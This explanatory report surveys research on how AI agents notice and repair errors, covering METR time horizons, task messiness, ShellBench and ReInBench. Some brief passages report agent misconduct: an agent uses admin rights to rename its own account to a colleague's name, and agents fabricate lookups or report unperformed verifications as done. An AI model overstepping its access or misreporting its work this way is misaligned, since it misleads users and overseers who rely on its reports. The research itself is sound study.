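# How AI agents recover from errors and adapt in messy, open-ended environments

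## What it means for an AI agent to recover from an error

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a chat program, and reading the results. The model works inside a harness, the software that provides the tools, keeps the agent's memory and runs this loop. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. Agents make mistakes, and the tools they depend on can fail and the information they use can be wrong. The outcome of a long task therefore depends on both how often something goes wrong and how often the agent corrects it.

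An AI agent recovers from an error when it removes the error or its effect through its own later actions, so that the task can continue. A related skill is adaptation, in which the agent keeps the same goal but revises its plan because a condition it relied on does not hold.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in which neither happened. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The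 run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

Engineers of dependable computer systems distinguish faults, errors and failures, and Wang and colleagues apply the same terms to agents. A fault is the cause, in this case the decision to rename an account. An error is a deviation from the correct state, here the wrong name in the company's records and the agent's false belief that Alex has received the question. A failure is a result that breaks the specification, here the missing server. Recovery has to happen between the error and the failure, and this run had 81 turns in which it could have happened.

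### The stages of recovery

An agent can recover from an error only if evidence of the error appears in something it reads. The agent then has to notice the evidence, find the cause, change its plan to address the cause, and check that the repair worked. In the run above, two of the agent's observations showed what had gone wrong, but it never reacted to them. If it had, it would have needed to repair both the name and the misdirected message, and a better plan would have started with the directory.

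An agent has clear evidence that something went wrong when a tool returns an error message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in which agents have to survive in a simulated world, most agents eventually got past explicit errors, though often only after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when there was no error signal. Many of an agent's own mistakes produce wrong results without an error message, and this report calls these silent failures. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool reports success because it did what the agent requested.

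Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task, from two collections published in 2025. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses fully repaired the damage.

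The sample holds only failed runs, so it would exclude most runs in which an agent caught and repaired its decisive error. The figures therefore show where recovery breaks down, but they cannot give a recovery rate. A language model did the annotation. In the runs that had earlier human labels for the decisive mistake, the model's choice of where the trouble began came within one step of the label 59% of the time. That is decent agreement for two questions that differ slightly, but Wang and colleagues have no second set of human annotations to report.

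Dokme and colleagues separated the stages more directly. They collected 129 moments at which an agent had just made a real error, restored the exact state of the environment at each, and had 12 models continue from there under four conditions. In the first, the model got no help. In the second, it was told that an earlier action had been an error. In the third, it was also told which action, and in the fourth, it also received a description of the damage and guidance for repairing it. If noticing the error were the main obstacle, being told only that one had occurred should have helped a great deal.

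In one of the three test environments, where users' requests follow a script, it made almost no difference, and neither did the location of the error. Guidance on how to repair the error raised the number of corrected errors from 10 to 70, out of 228 runs in which Dokme and colleagues had shown that the error could be fixed. For those errors, working out what to do was the harder part, and most runs failed even with guidance. Across environments, the best model completed 16% of recoveries alone and 27% with guidance.

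Definitions start to matter at the last stage, checking the result. *Sentry* (2026), which describes a system for repairing agents' failures while they run, counts a failure as resolved only if the agent stops the faulty behavior and resumes valid progress grounded in what it observes. A change of action is too weak a test because, in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents typically responded with a new plan that changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the same loop came back in a different form.

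Finishing the task is also too weak a test of recovery. In the environment of personal apps that Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the original task left the error in place, and some of those left a duplicate payment. They therefore count a recovery as complete only if the agent corrected the error, left protected data intact and finished the task. Where there is a user, the agent must also have told the user about the error, made no false claims and followed the service's rules.

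Agents can recover without visibly going through every stage. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web task in which an agent browsed redundantly and then got back on course without mentioning the detour. The paper's annotation scheme therefore marks recognition and recovery separately, and counts an agent as recovered once the local error is gone, whether or not the whole task succeeds. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in *SecondChance*, so a recovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing which standard it uses.

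### Whose fault it was

The renamed account was the agent's own error, because the agent had adequate information and chose badly. Wang and colleagues trace 42% of their failed runs to decisions like that. In another 26%, the agent made something up, such as a lookup result or a verification it had never performed. The cause in such cases lies in the agent's trajectory, so an agent that rereads its earlier steps can in principle find it.

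A changed environment is different because the agent may have done nothing wrong yet. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to pick a restaurant for four people from a folder of 180 files. A web page saved in May lists one bistro as open until 10 p.m., but according to an email from the afternoon of the dinner, the bistro has closed to walk-ins for a private party. A plan based on the saved page was sensible until the email arrived, and the agent now needs to adapt by preferring the newer record and choosing again. Rereading its own reasoning would not help, because the reasoning was sound and the bistro's availability changed.

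An agent can also inherit an error from someone else. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The team then worked on the wrong question and could not have discovered this by checking its answer against its instructions. To recover from such an error, an agent has to go back to the original task or doubt instructions that look correct.

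Harnesses can introduce faults too. In 26 of 58 runs from one part of the older data, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the lead agent. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed another agent for most of these 25 failures, usually the one that browsed the web.

The origin of a fault limits which remedies can work. One obvious remedy is to save the agent's state at intervals and roll back when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues judge that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, and would have recurred after a rollback. A rollback also can't undo the agent's effects on the outside world, such as a message it has sent, and the restored agent may repeat an action such as a payment.

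Some errors cannot be fixed with the tools an agent has. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors they studied and proved that 15 could not be repaired with the tools available. They could establish neither for the remaining 57. An agent that leaves one of the 15 uncorrected has not failed at correction, but it should still tell the user honestly what happened.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

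A small error rate is enough to ruin a long task, and a good recovery rate is enough to save it. Let e be the probability that a step introduces an error, and r the probability that the agent later removes that error. A step then does lasting damage with probability e(1 − r). If a single unrepaired error sinks the task, and if the steps are independent of one another, the probability of success over n steps is

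(1 − e(1 − r))^n

Take an agent that errs on 2% of its steps:

| Recovery probability r | Lasting errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Task length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 0.5 | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 82% | 346 steps |

An agent that never recovered would have to cut its errors to one in 500 steps to match the bottom row. The last column also shows that gains in recovery are worth more the better an agent already is. Going from no recovery to one error in two doubles the length of task that the agent can manage half the time. Going from there to nine in ten multiplies it by five. (The research organization METR tracks a related quantity, the time horizon, which measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them.)

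The formula is a rough guide because real steps are not independent. In 74 of the 95 failed runs, agents kept and reused the corrupted information, so one error led to the next. Recovery also takes extra steps; Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into one of 80. Repairs do not always last, either. When open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) corrected an error with guidance in the scripted environment of *SecondChance*, they later undid the correction in roughly one run in six.

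The assumption that matters most for interpreting test scores is that r is the same everywhere. Suppose an agent always recovers on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average r is 0.5, for which the table gives a success rate of 37%. But it completes all of the first half and 13% of the second, so its actual success rate is about 57%. All of its failures are in the second half, where trying again is unlikely to help much. Similar patterns appear in measurements.

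### One success or success every time

Evaluators use three measures of an agent's success over repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks the agent solves in a single run, pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k runs. Pass@k is closer to peak skill, the hardest thing an agent can do at least sometimes under good conditions. Pass^k is closer to robustness, or how well success holds up when conditions vary, things break or the task is repeated.

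ShellBench, the source of the restaurant task, reports all three. Koc and colleagues built its 100 tasks from patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Each of the 90 tasks with a written rubric comes with a folder of files (median 188), including outdated records and sometimes phishing emails. They ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts each. One model did not run in one of the harnesses, which leaves 53,100 runs. The choice of harness made little difference on average, with means between 42.9% and 45.2% across the five.

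Scoring is all or nothing. On the rubric tasks, another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges the result against a list of criteria, some for correct work and some for safety, and a run passes only if it meets every one. The other ten tasks are scored by code tests. Because scoring is based on what the agent leaves behind, the pass rate combines e and r, and an agent that made several mistakes and fixed them scores the same as one that made none.

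This standard is strict, and for some purposes too strict. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the note did not name the files behind the decision, and they got the same grade as a run that chose a closed bistro. The judge is also imperfect. Human annotators who graded a sample of its decisions disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes, and under all-or-nothing scoring one wrongful fail is enough to fail the whole run.

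The safety criteria identify failures that a test of correctness alone would miss. Across all runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion, as did 9.9% of the runs whose work was otherwise correct. On a task about freight charges, 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Some safety failures are less serious. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the criterion that runs failed most often requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup also fails, so the safety figures partly measure incomplete answers.

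The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of single attempts. It solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%. Astra's failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. It failed about a quarter of the tasks all three times, and its results varied between attempts on only another quarter.

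Some of that clustering comes from the rubrics. Astra's single-attempt score rises to 74.7% without the criteria on naming sources and on stale information, so a good part of its failures came from requirements specific to particular tasks. Noise in the judging has the opposite effect. It makes attempts look more independent than they were, so the real clustering may well be stronger than it appears in the scores. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that each run was judged once, so the judge may account for some of the variation between attempts. In a separate check, 6 of 40 unchanged submissions received both a pass and a fail when the judge graded them repeatedly.

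Retries therefore help much less than they would if attempts were independent. After one failed attempt, two more independent ones would produce at least one success 86% of the time. On the measured figures, the chance is about 34%, and that assumes somebody knows the first attempt failed. A business that gives an agent the same kind of job every day has to plan around the 48.8%. Someone who needs only one success, and can switch to a different task instead of repeating the same one, has a roughly 95% chance of getting it from three tasks drawn at random.

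## METR's comparison of tidy and messy tasks

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. METR bases these horizons mostly on tidy tasks, in which the instructions are complete, the environment stays mostly the same unless the agent changes it, and a program can score the answer. METR has tried to estimate how much that tidiness raises agents' scores, first by rating its own tasks for messiness and later by having people review agents' work.

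### From human hours to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from ones that take a person a second or two, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, to ones that take up to 30 hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, except for 21 tasks whose length they estimated. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

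For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because the bracket is zero when t equals h, and σ(0) is one half. The slope β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and it averages roughly 0.6 on these tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* With that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

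The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models have much longer horizons, but METR's analysis of messiness uses models from this period.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The two hours are also not an experienced employee's time, which can be much shorter. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor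 about an hour and a half, and the models failed to complete it in all 30 runs.

An agent with a two-hour time horizon may also reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, as those on ShellBench were, so something other than length must make those tasks hard.

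### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues suspected that messiness was part of the answer. They marked which of 16 features each task had, leaving out the 66 shortest tasks, which consist of a single step. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

| Feature | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a complete real task, and nobody has simplified it |
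| Limited resource | success depends on using something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | the agent cannot easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | an early mistake could easily lower the achievable score for good |
| Changing environment | the surroundings change in ways that matter, even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | it is hard to tell whether the agent or something else caused an effect |
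| No purely automatic scoring | a person has to judge at least some results |
| Unstated purpose | an answer can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scorer checks for this |
| Unstated scoring | the agent has to choose a course without knowing exactly what earns points |
| Competing agents | opponents exploit the agent's weak moves |
| No means of checking | the task offers no way to test an answer during the run |
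| Real-time coordination | the agent has to coordinate with others or manage several live processes at once |
| Self-modification | the agent has to change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | the agent needs facts that it could not know beforehand |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

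Several of these features make recovery especially hard. An agent has a good chance of repairing a mistake if it can return to the starting state, the damage is not permanent, it can tell what its own actions caused, and it can test the result. As an example of unclear causes, Kwa and colleagues describe a computing system that sometimes slows down for reasons the instructions don't mention. An agent that has just changed some code can't easily tell whether its change caused a slowdown, so it may undo a good change or keep a bad one.

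A task counts as allowing irreversible mistakes if a person at the 20th percentile of those with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work. Competition tends to raise that chance. In chess, for example, one blunder can make winning much less likely.

Most of METR's tasks do not limit resources in any important way, very few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent acts. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

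Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each additional messiness feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points on average, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. If the same trend continued, success at writing a research paper would be between 47 and 96 points lower than on a task of the same length with average messiness. But the set contains no tasks that messy, so this can't be checked.

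The 8 points may also be an overestimate. Kwa and colleagues chose features they expected to give agents trouble, and they acknowledge that this biases the selection somewhat against the models of the time. The effect could be smaller for models with different weaknesses.

It is also hard to predict which kinds of mess will cause trouble. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in a folder of research papers, and the question named the source as the "AR report". Kwa and colleagues made a messier version in which the folders had random numbers for names, the files had meaningless names, and the question didn't name the report. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%. In the tidy version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document used a slightly different name, and guessed instead of adapting its search.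 Without a name to search for, it looked more widely.

For forecasts, the trend over time matters more than the size of the penalty. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier half. If this pattern continues, agents will reach a given success rate on messy tasks too, but later than on tidy ones. The main weakness of this evidence is that the tasks in the "messier" half, with scores of up to 8, are not very messy. Their improvement is some evidence of similar progress on slightly messier tasks, but much weaker evidence about tasks with scores of 12.

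Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs to see what went wrong. An older version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its 31 failed runs, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. That is an improvement in recovery, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting an answer without checking it, up from about a quarter for GPT-4.

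The agents still depended heavily on clear feedback. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length involved guessing a hidden function when every test of a guess carried a penalty. On another task, agents knew that a local file contained the manual for a programming interface, but they typically guessed the interface's addresses and opened the manual only after an error message. An agent that works like this can do well when its mistakes produce error messages, but it is vulnerable to failures that produce none.

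### Passing the tests and finishing the work

Tasks that are scored automatically are tidy in one sense, because a program can only check what somebody has written a test for. METR's *Research Update* measured the difference this makes on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted them without seeing the maintainers' tests.

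The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 solutions by hand, 4 of which had passed. The project could not have used any of the 15 without changes.

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
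| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of these problems. The reviewers, who were not the projects' maintainers, estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. They call these estimates very rough.

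The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, which is close to what METR's curve would predict for a model with a time horizon of about an hour on tasks averaging 1.3 hours. The rest of the gap came from requirements that the tests did not cover. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, and a smaller project might have accepted some of the work. Four passing solutions are also too few to support a precise rate.

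METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is larger and uses better judges. SWE-bench Verified is a popular test of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expresses its results relative to that 68%.

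After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the average acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score. Some rejections concerned only style or a project's conventions, but in others the solution broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

The earlier study found nothing usable, and the larger size of its tasks may explain much of this. The human solutions in the SWE-bench sample changed an average of about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. A longer solution gives an agent more chances to break a convention that no test covers.

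The 2026 study also provides some evidence on whether agents are improving as fast at messy work as at tidy work. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if only models that were the best at their release count. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence of slower progress, which seems right. Acceptance is clearly lower than test scores, at least for models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, but whether it is also rising more slowly remains uncertain.

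In both studies, the agents had one attempt and received no reviewer comments, so they had no chance to recover from a rejection. A human developer normally reads the comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems. An agent that forgot the documentation may add it correctly once told, so the rejections are better evidence of how often agents stopped too early than of how well they respond to criticism.

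### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Success then falls the way radioactive material decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

success = 2^(−t/T50)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the formula for long tasks from the previous section, with length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

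The model predicts how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to complete it more reliably. For an 80% success rate, t = T50 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32 × T50, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same calculation, the 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord takes the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The shape of the curve does not establish the point about recovery, because an agent that always repairs nine errors in ten would still have a success rate that falls exponentially with task length, just with a longer half-life. Showing that agents recover badly requires looking at what they do after a mistake.

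METR's 80% horizons were also shorter than Ord's model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found them to be between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. Ord considered the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a quarter (15 minutes against 59), close enough to his prediction given the noise. But the 80% horizons are consistently too short across models, so agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies.

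One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival, which adds one parameter to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, an agent's risk of failing in any given minute is highest at the start and falls as it continues. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested, and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. At 0.7, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as METR found. Hamilton's result persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

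Another explanation is that METR's set mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length. If an agent can never do certain tasks, however short, those tasks lower its success rate at every length, and the longest tasks it completes are mostly ones that suit it. The combined curve then looks as if the risk of failure fell over time, even if that risk stays constant within each task. Ord pointed this out in a footnote to his first paper, and GPT-5's results on tasks of similar length are direct evidence of such a mixture. METR's data record whether an agent succeeded on a task of a given length, but not when a failed run went wrong, so they cannot show on their own that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

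The figure of a fifth is also partly a result of METR's method. The fitted curve has only two parameters, and its average slope of 0.6 sets the ratio at almost exactly a fifth. In METR's later list of the measure's limits, one of the paper's main authors warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. Doing better on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent gets no worse at short tasks.

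The choice of curve makes little difference near the middle and a great deal at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the three formulas give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 25% |
| Falling risk (k = 0.6) | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 35% |
| METR's curve (β = 0.6) | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 35% |

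With these round values, the falling-risk curve and METR's curve give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about six. Ord, working from Hamilton's results, gives a factor of 20. The data can't show which curve is right, since each fitted better for seven of Hamilton's 14 models. According to METR's list of limitations, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99% success.

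Hamilton also fitted his curve to the people who had attempted METR's tasks and got a k of about 0.37, well below any leading model. He suggests that people are better at correcting their errors as they go. Ord had noticed the same pattern earlier. The people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant risk would leave 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that doesn't match his own formula.)

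The comparison is suggestive, but other differences could explain the result. Ord notes that the human results combine people of different ability, which flattens the curve just as combining different tasks does. METR's payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, which would add failures unrelated to error correction. Hamilton warns that he estimated two related parameters from limited data.

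### The dispute over METR's tasks

Critics complain mainly that the tasks are too few and too unlike real work. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, notes that only six tasks in METR's original set took people between two and four hours, and that most of these were cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon considerably by training it on such contests. METR has since enlarged the set. METR's list of limits acknowledges that long tasks remained scarce, but defends the overall trend. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude since 2019, so a twofold error for one model hardly changes the estimated growth rate.

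The time a task takes humans is a rough guide to its difficulty for AI models, even within METR's set. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, the assumption worked fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some past growth look more impressive on METR's chart than it was, but the horizons of current leading models are beyond the 2-to-30-minute range.

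In other domains, simple properties of a task can be almost useless for predicting its difficulty. In METR's comparison of domains, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1's success did not correlate significantly with the price the client had paid, which surprised METR because the jobs resembled its own software tasks.

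METR's estimates of horizons in other domains varied widely. In 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. In one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that its creators examined, so an agent could fail even when it had chosen the right action. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, but from a lower level. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Except for the self-driving data, all of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and METR expects real tasks to be harder in every domain.

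The estimates for recent models have become much less certain. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. METR also says that the tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of a professional's job.

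Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference from real work is large and growing. He compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI, and reports that agents there manage far shorter tasks than forecast. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The debate has lacked this kind of evidence from real work. But employees choose which tasks to give to an agent and may change their choices as models improve, so a company's internal horizon can change for reasons other than ability. METR's own measurements could also be sound even if the forecasts and extrapolations are wrong.

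METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Models remained weaker where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to the messy end of METR's scale than most of the 2025 set, so repeating them with later models would better test whether progress on messy work keeps pace.

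## How often agents correct their own errors in office and web tasks

METR's data can't be used to measure recovery directly. That requires someone to read trajectories step by step, mark every error and check whether the agent later removed it. ReInBench, the dataset behind *When to Intervene?*, appeared in October 2026 and contains 1,259 trajectories from office and web tasks annotated in this way. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors.

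### How ReInBench labels errors

Agents that operated a desktop computer produced 986 of the trajectories. They ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 and worked from screenshots on tasks such as editing spreadsheets or moving information between applications. A web-browsing agent running on GPT-5 produced the other 273.

Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trajectory and settled the labels together. The researchers could see the models' labels as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with the models.

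For each error, the annotators looked for the step where it began, the step where the agent showed it had noticed, and the step where the error was gone. An agent showed it had noticed by saying so or by making a correction aimed at the error. The annotators also wrote down what they would have to observe to count the error as gone. Several failed attempts to repair an error counted as part of the same error, but an error that came back after a successful repair counted as a new one.

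In one trajectory, an agent searched for a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure airport field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed this small mistake at step 5, but it had to get back to the search form and didn't reopen Delta's site until step 8.

### Quick repairs and lasting errors

On desktop tasks, the agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8%. On web tasks, they repaired 66 of 201, or 32.8%. The web agent ran on a different model in a different harness, so the gap doesn't show that errors on websites are harder to repair. The web trajectories also contain no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence that an error was gone and may have missed some repairs.

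When agents repaired an error, they took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest repairs took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks. Agents typically noticed an error in about one step, but the number of steps they then took to repair it varied much more, especially on the web. Of the desktop errors that agents visibly noticed and repaired, 73.3% were gone within two steps of being noticed.

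ReInBench's timings leave out unrepaired errors, including those that no agent noticed, so they can't show that errors are generally easy to notice. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence of the error appeared but no agent acted on it. Such errors would lower ReInBench's recovery rate but would not appear in its timings.

The desktop results also allow a rough comparison of models. Dividing the errors by the number of runs gives the following:

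| Model | Runs | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.9 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.0 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.8 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many errors uncorrected as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made roughly half as many errors (e in the formula for long tasks) and repaired a larger share of them (r). The fall in e contributed slightly more to the improvement. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but still left slightly fewer errors per run because it made fewer, so a high recovery rate doesn't by itself make an agent more dependable.

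The models also succeeded on different tasks. Among the tasks where all three models made errors and at least one repaired all of its own, all three did so on only 7.8%, and just one did on 52.9%. One run per model on each task isn't enough to tell whether this small overlap is due to chance or to the models having different strengths, in which case a second model could succeed where the first failed.

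### Why partial recovery barely helps

Among the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none.

This is roughly what one would expect if a single uncorrected error is usually enough to make a task fail. An agent that fixes two wrong cells in a spreadsheet and leaves a third still hands in a wrong spreadsheet. The comparison is also biased in favor of runs with no recovery, because they may contain only one error, while runs with partial recovery must contain at least two. Partial recovery may therefore have helped somewhat, but the greater number of errors in those runs hid the benefit.

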